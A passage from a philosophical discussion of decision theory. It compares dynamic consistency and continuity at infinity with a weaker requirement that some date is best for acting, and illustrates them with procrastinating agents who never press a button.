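For agents who rank dates, dynamic consistency and continuity at infinity together imply the requirement, because they ensure that some date is best and is still best when it arrives. The requirement doesn't imply either axiom. Someone who changes her mind every morning for 99 days and then finds it best to do X on the hundredth satisfies it.

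It also rules out far fewer reasonable agents than they do, since the student, the person with the tree and someone saving champagne for a birthday can all satisfy it. But it needs an exception for bad luck, because the tired swimmer might never get the rest she expects.

Even then, the axiom doesn't guarantee that X will happen. The agents who each leave the button for the next agent satisfy the axiom, because pressing now is worth 1 to each of them and nothing is worth more. They never press it, because each mistakenly believes that waiting is just as good. A stricter axiom could require that on some day, doing X is better than leaving it until any later day. That would forbid these agents, but also anyone who wants X to happen and doesn't mind when.
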